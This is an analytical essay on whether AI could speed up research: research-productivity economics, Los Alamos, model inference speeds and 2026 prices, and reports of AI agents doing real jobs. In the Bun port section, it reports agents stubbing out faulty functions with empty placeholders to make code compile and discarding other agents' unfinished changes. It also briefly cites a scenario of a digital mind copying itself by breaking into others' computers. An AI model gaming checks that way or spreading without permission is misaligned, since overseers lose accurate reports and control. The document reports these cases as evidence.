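In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, final version 2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort in several fields with the progress it produced. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so it isn't a literal count of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as at the start. Estimates of this increase for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each firm's research one counts. Intel's own effort grew 347-fold, but in 1971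 it did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

These findings are about productivity, the progress per unit of effort. They don't show how much faster chips would have improved in 1971 if the industry had employed 18 times as many researchers. The problems of 2014 may have been harder, or the extra researchers may have hindered each other, and either would produce the same figures.

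On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considers a third possibility, that only the best researchers make progress and they would have joined the field anyway. Adding half a million merely competent people to five geniuses would then achieve nothing. Alexander rejects this as the main explanation because the number of geniuses should have grown with the population. He thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. He contrasts phosphorus, which one man found in his own urine, with element 117, which took an accelerator in Tennessee, two Russian facilities and an international team.

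### Why nobody knows λ for human researchers

Economists usually estimate λ, the exponent for how much extra researchers speed up a field, from an equation of the form

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the level of technology already reached, I is research effort, θ is a constant, and β describes how quickly problems get harder.

The historical growth rates fit many pairs of λ and β, because A and I have grown together. In the data that Bloom and colleagues use, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%. If both grow steadily, the equation holds whenever λ × 5.15 = β × 1.41. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. In the first case, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and problems get harder very fast. In the second, doubling the effort raises the pace by 41%, and problems get harder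 half as fast.

Real growth is uneven, which helps a little in separating λ from β. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate that 67 years of data are worth roughly three independent observations for this purpose, because the two series have a correlation of 0.974 (67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3.4). Their best fit gives λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. The usual 95% range would then run from slightly below zero, where extra researchers slow progress, to nearly 3. They conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

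With so little evidence, researchers assume a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues write that there is no consensus on it. They set it to 1 in their main analysis and try 3/4 as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 3/4 from them, so its figure is an assumption rather than independent evidence. Erdil and colleagues also cite a pooling of earlier published estimates that found strong diminishing returns, with an average exponent of around 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort raises the pace by only 15%.

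Some of the disagreement is about what λ measures. If a field grows by hiring less able people, counting heads makes extra researchers look less useful. Measuring effort by wages at least partly corrects for this, because less able researchers earn less. The period over which a field grows also matters. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication if a field doubles within a year than if it grows slowly, and Brooks's late project is an extreme case of sudden growth.

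A direct test would give teams of different sizes the same problem, the same starting knowledge, and the same amount of time, so that larger teams wouldn't also face harder problems. Trammell proposes such an experiment for AI agents. With people, it would mean paying hundreds of scientists to duplicate each other's research, which is probably why nobody has done it on any scale.

### Los Alamos

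The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, a popular example of how quickly brilliant people can work, was a small part of the Manhattan Project. It opened in spring 1943 under Robert Oppenheimer, with several present and future Nobel laureates among its staff and advisers, and tested the first atomic bomb 27 months later. *The New World* (1962), Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, puts the project's spending through 1945 at about $1.9 billion. About 4% of that went to Los Alamos, 63% to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium, and 21% to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium.

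The laboratory developed a different bomb for each material. The dates below follow the standard histories, including *Critical Assembly* (1993), the technical history of Los Alamos by Hoddeson and colleagues.

| | Uranium bomb | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Main design settled | February 1945 | End of February 1945 |
| Parts other than the core ready | Early May 1945 | July 1945 |
| First core ready | 24 July 1945 | Early July 1945 |
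| First explosion | 6 August 1945 (Hiroshima) | 16 July 1945 (Trinity test) |

The uranium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so dependable that the laboratory never tested it at full scale. The rest of the bomb was ready nearly three months before its core, because the plants had to separate uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, from an almost identical isotope. If the designers at Los Alamos had thought ten times faster, the bomb would still have exploded on about the same day. Design and production ran at the same time, so faster design would have saved even less time than Amdahl's law predicts for steps that follow one another.

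Thinking limited progress on the plutonium bomb for much longer. The laboratory had planned a gun for plutonium too. In spring 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from a reactor contained more of an isotope that fissions spontaneously than the tiny samples made earlier in a cyclotron. With that much of the isotope, a gun bomb would blow itself apart before the two pieces had fully met. Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun in July and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed implosion in 1943, but nobody knew how to make the squeeze even enough.

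Solving that took most of a year. The laboratory needed explosive "lenses" to shape the blast, detonators that fired almost simultaneously, and ways to see inside an explosion. Much of the work consisted of casting a charge, firing it, studying the result and trying again. Better ideas sometimes shortened the work. Robert Christy, for example, suggested a solid core instead of a hollow one, which was less efficient but much less sensitive to an uneven squeeze. Late deliveries of lens moulds then helped delay the test past its 4 July target.

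An earlier solution would still have saved little time. Hanford's first large reactor started up in September 1944 and lost power within about a day. Physicists quickly traced the problem to xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the engineers could overcome it because they had built room for extra fuel. But the first Hanford plutonium didn't reach Los Alamos until February 1945, and the laboratory finished the first core only two weeks before the test. A finished implosion design in July 1944 might have moved the test up by a few weeks, though the plutonium would have sat in storage if the laboratory had needed another six months.

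Some of the delays in production were due to unsolved technical problems, however. The largest uranium plant was held up while engineers developed a barrier with microscopic holes that could survive a corrosive gas. Able people also sped up production directly. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer realised that the US Navy's method of enriching uranium with heat, which couldn't make bomb material economically by itself, could provide slightly enriched uranium for the other plants. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, had a plant running by the autumn, and later regretted not seeing the method's value sooner. Groves had also paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because he didn't know which would work. This was wasteful, but trying them one after another might have taken years longer.

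Los Alamos also had the usual problems of groups. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman recalled that the young soldiers who ran the punched-card calculators didn't know what they were calculating, and had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman was speaking thirty years later and may have exaggerated, and the group also improved its methods at the same time, so the explanation doesn't account for all of the ninefold gain.

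Another of Feynman's stories shows the difference between parallel work and serial speed. His group was finishing nearly two problems a month, so someone assumed that it could solve one urgent problem in two or three weeks. Feynman had to explain that the machines worked on several problems at once, and that each problem took much longer than that to finish.

### What ability can shorten

A team of very capable people would lose less time to training, because they learn faster and already know more. They would make fewer wrong turns, and they could keep the team small, which avoids most of the communication links Brooks described. Their largest gains would probably come from seeing that some of the work was unnecessary, as Christy did. No study has reliably measured these effects, since nobody can rerun the same project with better people.

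More capable researchers would still have to tell each other what they found, sleep, and wait for results. Extra ability also helps less when a project lacks materials than when it lacks ideas, and Los Alamos lacked each at different times. It may not be clear from a project's schedule which shortage is delaying it. In early 1945 the implosion group looked like the cause of any delay, but even if it had finished earlier, the plutonium supply would have allowed a test only slightly sooner.

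We can learn little from these studies about how many AI researchers could usefully work together. Human λ reflects the time spent training newcomers, the lower ability of later hires, rivalry over credit, and meetings, and copies of one AI system might avoid much of that. But copies may also share the same blind spots, in which case a thousand of them could duplicate more work than a thousand people would. Nobody knows the human value of λ, and it could be too low or too high for AI systems.

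The Hanford reactors are a better guide, because they would have produced plutonium at the same rate for any designer. But this applies only to a designer who needs that much plutonium and has no quicker way to make it. Oppenheimer found a way to get uranium sooner while the plants were already running, and we can't tell from his example how many similar shortcuts he and his colleagues missed.

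## Brains and computers compared as physical systems

A brain's parts are slower than a computer's. In a list of digital advantages that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about two billion steps a second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while processors can exchange signals as light, at up to 300 million metres per second.

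### Signal delay and size

Bostrom argues that slow signals limit how big a brain can be while still working as one unit. Suppose any two parts of it have to be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The signal then has 5 milliseconds each way, in which it covers 0.6 metres at 120 metres per second. The brain has to fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of

V = (π/6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 m³.

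That is about 80 times the volume of a human brain, but it is based on a signal speed of 120 metres per second, which only the thickest axons reach. Many fibres in the cortex carry signals at less than 10 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the sphere would be 5 centimetres across, which is smaller than the brain.

Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ for an electronic system, about the size of a dwarf planet. This corresponds to a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, with signals travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, roughly the speed of light in glass fibre. If signals travelled at full light speed, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ m³.

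However, communication across a computer that big would be slow relative to its processing speed. In 10 milliseconds a neuron can fire twice, while a 2 GHz processor completes 20 million steps, so a signal would take 20 million steps to cross the planet-sized machine and return. For the round trip to take only two steps, as in Bostrom's brain, the machine would have to be about 15 centimetres across, roughly the size of a human head. Fast signals let designers build a much larger machine or a much faster one, but the larger the machine, the longer signals take to travel between its parts.

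### Why faster switches don't make thought equally fast

One neuron firing does more computation than one transistor switching, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, which takes a processor many steps. The brain's neurons, somewhat fewer than 100 billion, also all work at the same time. Bostrom points out that the brain depends on this parallel processing, because anything it does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row.

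If Anyone Builds It allows for a machine needing many steps to reproduce one firing of a neuron. In its example, transistors switch a billion times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second. If reproducing one firing took a thousand switches in a row, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a prediction. They leave out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence.

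The calculation seems reasonable for a machine that has a separate circuit for every neuron. Nobody has built one on the scale of a human brain, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the simplest version, with hard-wired connections, couldn't learn. Today's AI chips instead keep a network's connection strengths in memory and fetch them when needed. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections took up one byte, the chip would need about 30 seconds to read them all once. For today's AI, the time taken to move data matters far more than transistor switching speed.

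### How fast a language model can write

*LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains the basic constraint, which is that a language model generates one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't write the end of a sentence while it is still writing the beginning. For every token, the chip has to read the model's active weights, the learned numbers that the model uses for that token. (Many large models use only some of their weights each time.) For a single stream of text, that gives an upper limit:

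tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

For example, a model with 49 billion active one-byte weights running on one H100 can write at most 3.35 trillion ÷ 49 billion ≈ 68 tokens per second.

The chip can do much more in total, because once it has read a weight it can apply that weight to many users' texts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives how many users a chip can serve before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For an H100, the number is about 300. Under ideal conditions and with short texts, the chip could write 68 tokens per second for each user, or about 20,000 in total. Someone waiting for one long answer would still get only 68 tokens per second, so the hardware is much better suited to parallel work than to serial speed.

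A language model reads faster than it writes for a similar reason. All the words of a finished document are available at the start, so the chip can process many of them together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that current models can take in several books in seconds. A single H100 running the 49-billion-weight model at full capacity could read a 10,000-word paper in a second or two, compared with 42 minutes for an average human reader.

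To write faster, a company can split the model across several chips, each of which reads only its share of the weights. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times for every layer, or stage, of the model. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token on n chips is

t = 2 × L × m × h × (√n − 1) + W / (n × B),

where L is the number of layers, m is the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), h is the delay between neighbouring chips (about a millionth of a second), W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is each chip's memory bandwidth. The first term is communication and the second is reading. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which gives these results for H100 chips:

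| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | none | about 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

The first row is only for comparison, since one chip couldn't hold this model. Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Large clusters can use better wiring than the formula assumes, so the real decline is probably more gradual. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips in Erdil's list reached about 150 tokens per second with this model in 2024, which suggests the estimate is about right.

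Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. Speed rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Reducing the delay between chips helps more than increasing bandwidth.

Better software can also make models generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed without making the output worse or more expensive. The guesses have to be right fairly often, so the gain is largest for predictable text.

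### Speeds and prices in 2026

The leading models normally write at about 50 tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 47 for that OpenAI model, based on customer requests that Vercel passes on. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, but it isn't meant to shorten the wait for the first token. OpenAI promised the same factor for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Fast mode for API Customers*. The gain on live traffic can be smaller. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page lists 84 tokens per second, 1.8 times the standard speed, for twice the price. The price is probably higher partly because fast serving often means handling fewer users at once, so each pays for a larger share of the chips.

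This premium has fallen quickly. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported in February that fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price, or $150 per million tokens written. By November, Anthropic charged $40 for fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5. The company recommends standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own, when no one is waiting for each reply.

Specialised chips are faster still. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed, on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. According to Cerebras (2026), each chip is a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processor cores. That memory can deliver 21,000 trillion bytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100's. The model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes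 its results to the next.

Memory that is thousands of times faster makes the model only 14 times faster, as expected from Amdahl's law. A wafer can read all its memory in about two millionths of a second. If the model took up 20 wafers (an invented number), reading the weights would take about 3% of the time per token at full speed. Arithmetic and communication presumably account for most of the rest. The speeds are the companies' own best cases, and in Cerebras's tests whole tasks finished only 5.6 to 6.9 times faster.

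OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to newer models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list.

### Comparing output with the human rate

At four characters per token and one bit per character, a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bits per second. This is 40 times the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for people. The same conversion gives the following figures for the 2026 models:

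| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 188 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 211 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 336 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 3,000 | up to 300 |

Even the largest multiple is well below the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares think possible, and much further below the ten million that one might infer from switching speeds. These multiples compare only the speed of output, so a wrong proof counts for as many bits as a correct one of the same length, and a wordy answer counts for more than a short one. The conversion from tokens also includes every character the model writes, whereas Zheng and Meister count only the information that matters to the task.

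As with the typist and the author of the same manuscript, the number of bits doesn't measure how much thinking produced the words. For a model, the count includes some of the thinking, because the model does much of its reasoning by writing tokens that the user may never see. A better model may need fewer tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens. If two models write at the same speed and one needs half as many tokens to reach an equally good answer, it finishes in half the time.

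The comparison does show that ordinary AI models can already put ideas into words much faster than people can.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10,000 watts, as much as 500 brains, but it can generate text for many users at once. If it served 500 users, each would account for about 20 watts, the same as a brain. If longer texts and a larger model reduced the number to 50, each would account for about 200 watts. These user numbers are illustrative, but a working copy of an AI model may not need hundreds of times as much power as a brain.

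This comparison, too, is between things that do different amounts of thinking. Genewein and colleagues mention that analog computation, which uses continuous signals rather than digits, could in principle be more energy-efficient, so biology may have an advantage.

Eating more doesn't make a person think faster, but an AI company can run more computation by buying more electricity, provided it can also get enough chips and cool them. After a certain point, extra chips stop making a single model faster, so most of the extra power would go into running more copies. Energy therefore limits how many copies a company can run at once more than how fast each copy can think.

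### Context and learning

A language model can use only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, which is roughly 840,000 words, or 84 papers of 10,000 words each. An average person would need about 59 hours to read that much. By comparison, Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items.

A long project can fill even a million-token context window. A model that wrote continuously and kept everything in its context would fill the window in about six hours at 47 tokens per second, or in 23 minutes at 750 tokens per second. Its software would then have to shorten or discard some of the earlier text, which may include something the model needs later. Good note-keeping is more important for a faster model because it reaches this point sooner.

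Long contexts also slow the model down. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the chip stores some intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them along with the weights. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that one read of the weights can serve several users, but each user has a separate store of these results. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's formula gives about 33 gigabytes of stored results per user at 100,000 tokens. The results for five such users would take up more memory than the model's weights.

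Newer designs compress the stored results, but demand is also rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage of compute soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long contexts. Such a shortage would raise the price of the best models and limit how many copies could work on long projects.

A model's weights contain far more than its context, but they usually change only when a developer trains the model. GPT-6 Astra's training data end on 30 April 2026, and Vercel lists its release as early September, so its weights were about four months out of date when customers could first use it. The model can look up recent events during a task, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless its software saves a note and supplies it in the next session.

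A human researcher who discovers that an instrument gives false readings still knows it the next day, and after months in the laboratory may also have a feel for the instrument that would be hard to write down. Current AI models can keep facts in writing, but they generally need more training to turn experience into a lasting skill. Developers can make small updates much faster than they can complete a full training run.

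### Copying and sharing what is learned

Sotala and Bostrom each argue that digital minds would also have advantages as a group. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) notes that a person takes nine months of pregnancy and then two or three decades to become productive, while copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware that runs it. Bostrom adds that a copy would start with everything the original knew, whereas a child is born with none of its parents' knowledge.

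Today's AI systems already have this advantage, since a company can train a model once and then load the same weights onto as many servers as it has. The number of copies depends on the hardware, and estimates of it can date quickly. In 2012 Sotala calculated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. He assumed that one mind would need 10¹³ operations per second and that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful. The largest models now need several data-centre chips just to hold their weights, which would rule out most home computers.

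Copying could also prevent fatigue. Sotala describes Carl Shulman's idea for uploads, which are human minds running as software. Their operators could save a copy of a rested upload, delete the working one when it tired, and start again from the saved copy. AI models work similarly by default, because each new session begins with the same weights. In both cases, restarting erases what was learned since the previous start.

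Human groups lose effort because their members have their own interests. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a large group tend to leave the work to others when everyone shares the benefit. Copies of a digital mind with identical goals and no self-interest wouldn't do this, and Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan". Copies of today's AI models share their weights but receive different instructions and see different information, so they can still pursue conflicting aims.

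Copies of the same AI should understand each other well. Sotala attributes many human misunderstandings to people connecting the same word with different concepts, a problem that copies would mostly avoid. He also suggests that digital minds might exchange thoughts directly. In practice, AI agents mostly send each other text, which the receiving copy can read almost at once but the sending copy must write one token at a time.

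Bostrom's most ambitious proposal for memory is that a billion copies could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. Today's systems can do part of this. Agents can read and write to a shared file, although each must fit what it reads into its own context. Providers can also save the intermediate results from processing a document and reuse them for later requests. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for such input to GPT-6 Astra instead of $10, so a thousand copies can start work with the same long document already processed for about a tenth of the usual price.

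Sharing skills is harder. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI systems could pool the changes that learning makes to their weights. Developers already do this during training, when many chips process different data and combine the results, but working copies don't yet routinely learn from each other this way. Bostrom says that direct transfer requires a standard format and wouldn't be possible between just any two minds. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a copy that reads another's laboratory notes may learn the result of an experiment without getting better at running experiments.

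## Tests and records of AI agents at work

A model that writes 50 tokens a second is faster than any typist, but what it writes may be wrong, and it may have to wait for a test before continuing. Records of whole jobs are therefore a better guide than writing speed to how much time AI agents save. The largest savings come from jobs in which a computer can check the result. Most of the figures come from the companies that make the models.

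### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must themselves release memory that a program no longer needs. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, but moving Bun to Rust meant rewriting 535,496 lines of code without changing what they did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with AI agents in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

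Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The 11 days and the estimate of a year therefore both come from the model's developer. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that this version works, having found a matching, still unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

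Before any agent translated code, Sumner spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to turning Zig into Rust. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Over the 11 days, he ran about 50 workflows, at most four at a time, with 16 agents in each. Typically, one agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others checked it for errors, and another corrected them.

The agents shared one set of files, and within about two minutes some of them were setting aside or discarding changes that others hadn't finished. Sumner banned the commands they used to do this and divided the agents among four sets of files, since a separate set for every agent would have filled the disk. Later, when he told agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders.

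The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took only about two days and fixing the first round of compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to start and pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. If the agents had written the code instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days. Part of the delay came from a disk speed limit that Sumner had forgotten to raise, which meant a single slow search could hold up all the work for minutes.

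The agents wrote 690 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, one agent would have needed about 160 days, so the port depended on parallel work. The 64 agents averaged only about 11 tokens per second each over the 11 days, presumably because they also had to read code, wait for tests and sometimes wait for Sumner to start the next workflow. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

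Few large jobs suit agents as well as porting Bun did. The old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and agents could translate most files separately. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. Sumner knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Anthropic reports that individual developers there also moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

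### Other gains that Anthropic reports

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

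These multiples measure how fast the code runs, not how fast Claude worked. They also depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. They are still useful for comparing models, because every model started from the same code.

The company gives several other examples. The table lists them with the port and the training code.

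| Job | With AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Porting Bun | 11 days | three engineers for about a year (estimate) |
| Speeding up training code | about 52× | about 4× in four to eight hours |
| Finding a setting that crashed training jobs | about 2 hours | two to three days (estimate) |
| More than 800 fixes for a type of software error | done within April 2026 | four years (estimate) |
| Getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one | 97% of the possible gain, in 800 agent-hours | 23%, two people in about a week |

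Every number in the table comes from Anthropic or its staff. For the three jobs marked as estimates, nobody did the work by hand, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are now out of date, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at such estimates.

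In the last row, people did attempt the job, so the comparison is more reliable. But the agents' 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week, so some of the agents' advantage came from working more hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method that the agents found didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

### Six days on an open research question

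All these jobs had a clear test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents work without one. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data tables fed to a model no longer resemble those it was trained on. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for running the model, as well as processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

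The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and produced finished papers. Most of the colleagues whom Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas.

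Both agents stopped exploring early when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent with the data tables tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and dropped each after small experiments. It then decided that no such detector could work, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap". About 110 hours remained before the original deadline, and the agent spent the time supporting that conclusion. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

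Both agents had AI reviewers, and their own reviewer accepted no drafts in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the complaints that the human graders later made, but listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or claiming less, and neither started over.

Lack of time doesn't explain this. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and also failed to make a new contribution. If the first agent had worked ten times faster, it would have given up on its last new idea after an hour and a half instead of 14 hours, and its paper would probably have been no better.

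The agents lacked a sense of when a result is good enough to publish and when an approach has failed. They also seemed not to know how much they could do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but these agents treated the last few hours before a deadline as too short to be useful. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that they learned this from text written by people, who work at a different speed. If so, the agents are losing some of the benefit of machine speed to a problem that training could fix.

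Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have led them to defend a weak result. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Still, the graders gave specific reasons in their reviews, and the AI reviewers, which had no such history, also rejected the drafts.

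### Judgement about experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the same model. This benchmark tests how well AI models choose experiments and interpret their results, a skill researchers often call research taste. In each of eight tasks, the tested model only described experiments, and a second AI agent wrote the code and ran them on a single H100 chip. The budget was 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

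Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs,

where both have to reach the same score. If an expert gets there in 40 hours and a model in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Kirgis and colleagues used, had a multiplier of 0.84, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best human. The highest belonged to the newer Claude Opus 5.5, at 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

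Opus 4.8 probably did so much better here partly because TasteVal gives the model a score to improve. In the research by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to decide for itself what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of their tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but it fits this explanation.

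Better judgement reduces the time spent waiting for experiments, which faster thinking can't do. In the earlier example of a ten-month project, the one month of waiting limited the speed-up to 10 times. Choosing experiments better, with a multiplier of 2.3, would cut that month to 13 days and raise the limit to 23 times. The multiplier may not hold for other kinds of research, because TasteVal's experiments are small, quick to score, and run one at a time.

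The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the final score alone, ignoring chip time, has a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach expert-level results is improving much faster than their ability to exceed those results.

The AI agents also have weaknesses that the multiplier doesn't show. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward invention. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem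 worth solving.

### What happens when agents work in teams

The port of Bun needed dozens of agents, but a larger team doesn't always help. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team, with the same tools and total number of tokens. On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials left for the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

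Coordination used much of the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while a team whose members talked both to a coordinator and to each other took about 44, which left fewer tokens for each piece of reasoning. The number of turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, slightly less steeply than Brooks's count of pairs in a human team. Kim and colleagues concluded that with more than three or four agents, each had too few tokens left for reasoning. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may need less discussion.

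Teams of agents look better when they can use more tokens. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about 4 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The extra tokens are often worth it for someone in a hurry, since the helpers search at the same time. A company with a fixed supply of chips might get more from using the tokens on separate projects.

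TasteVal includes a small test of whether dividing the work helps. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 design experiments and write the code itself, instead of passing its ideas to a separate coder. The single agent did about as well as the pair and cost about half as much in model use.

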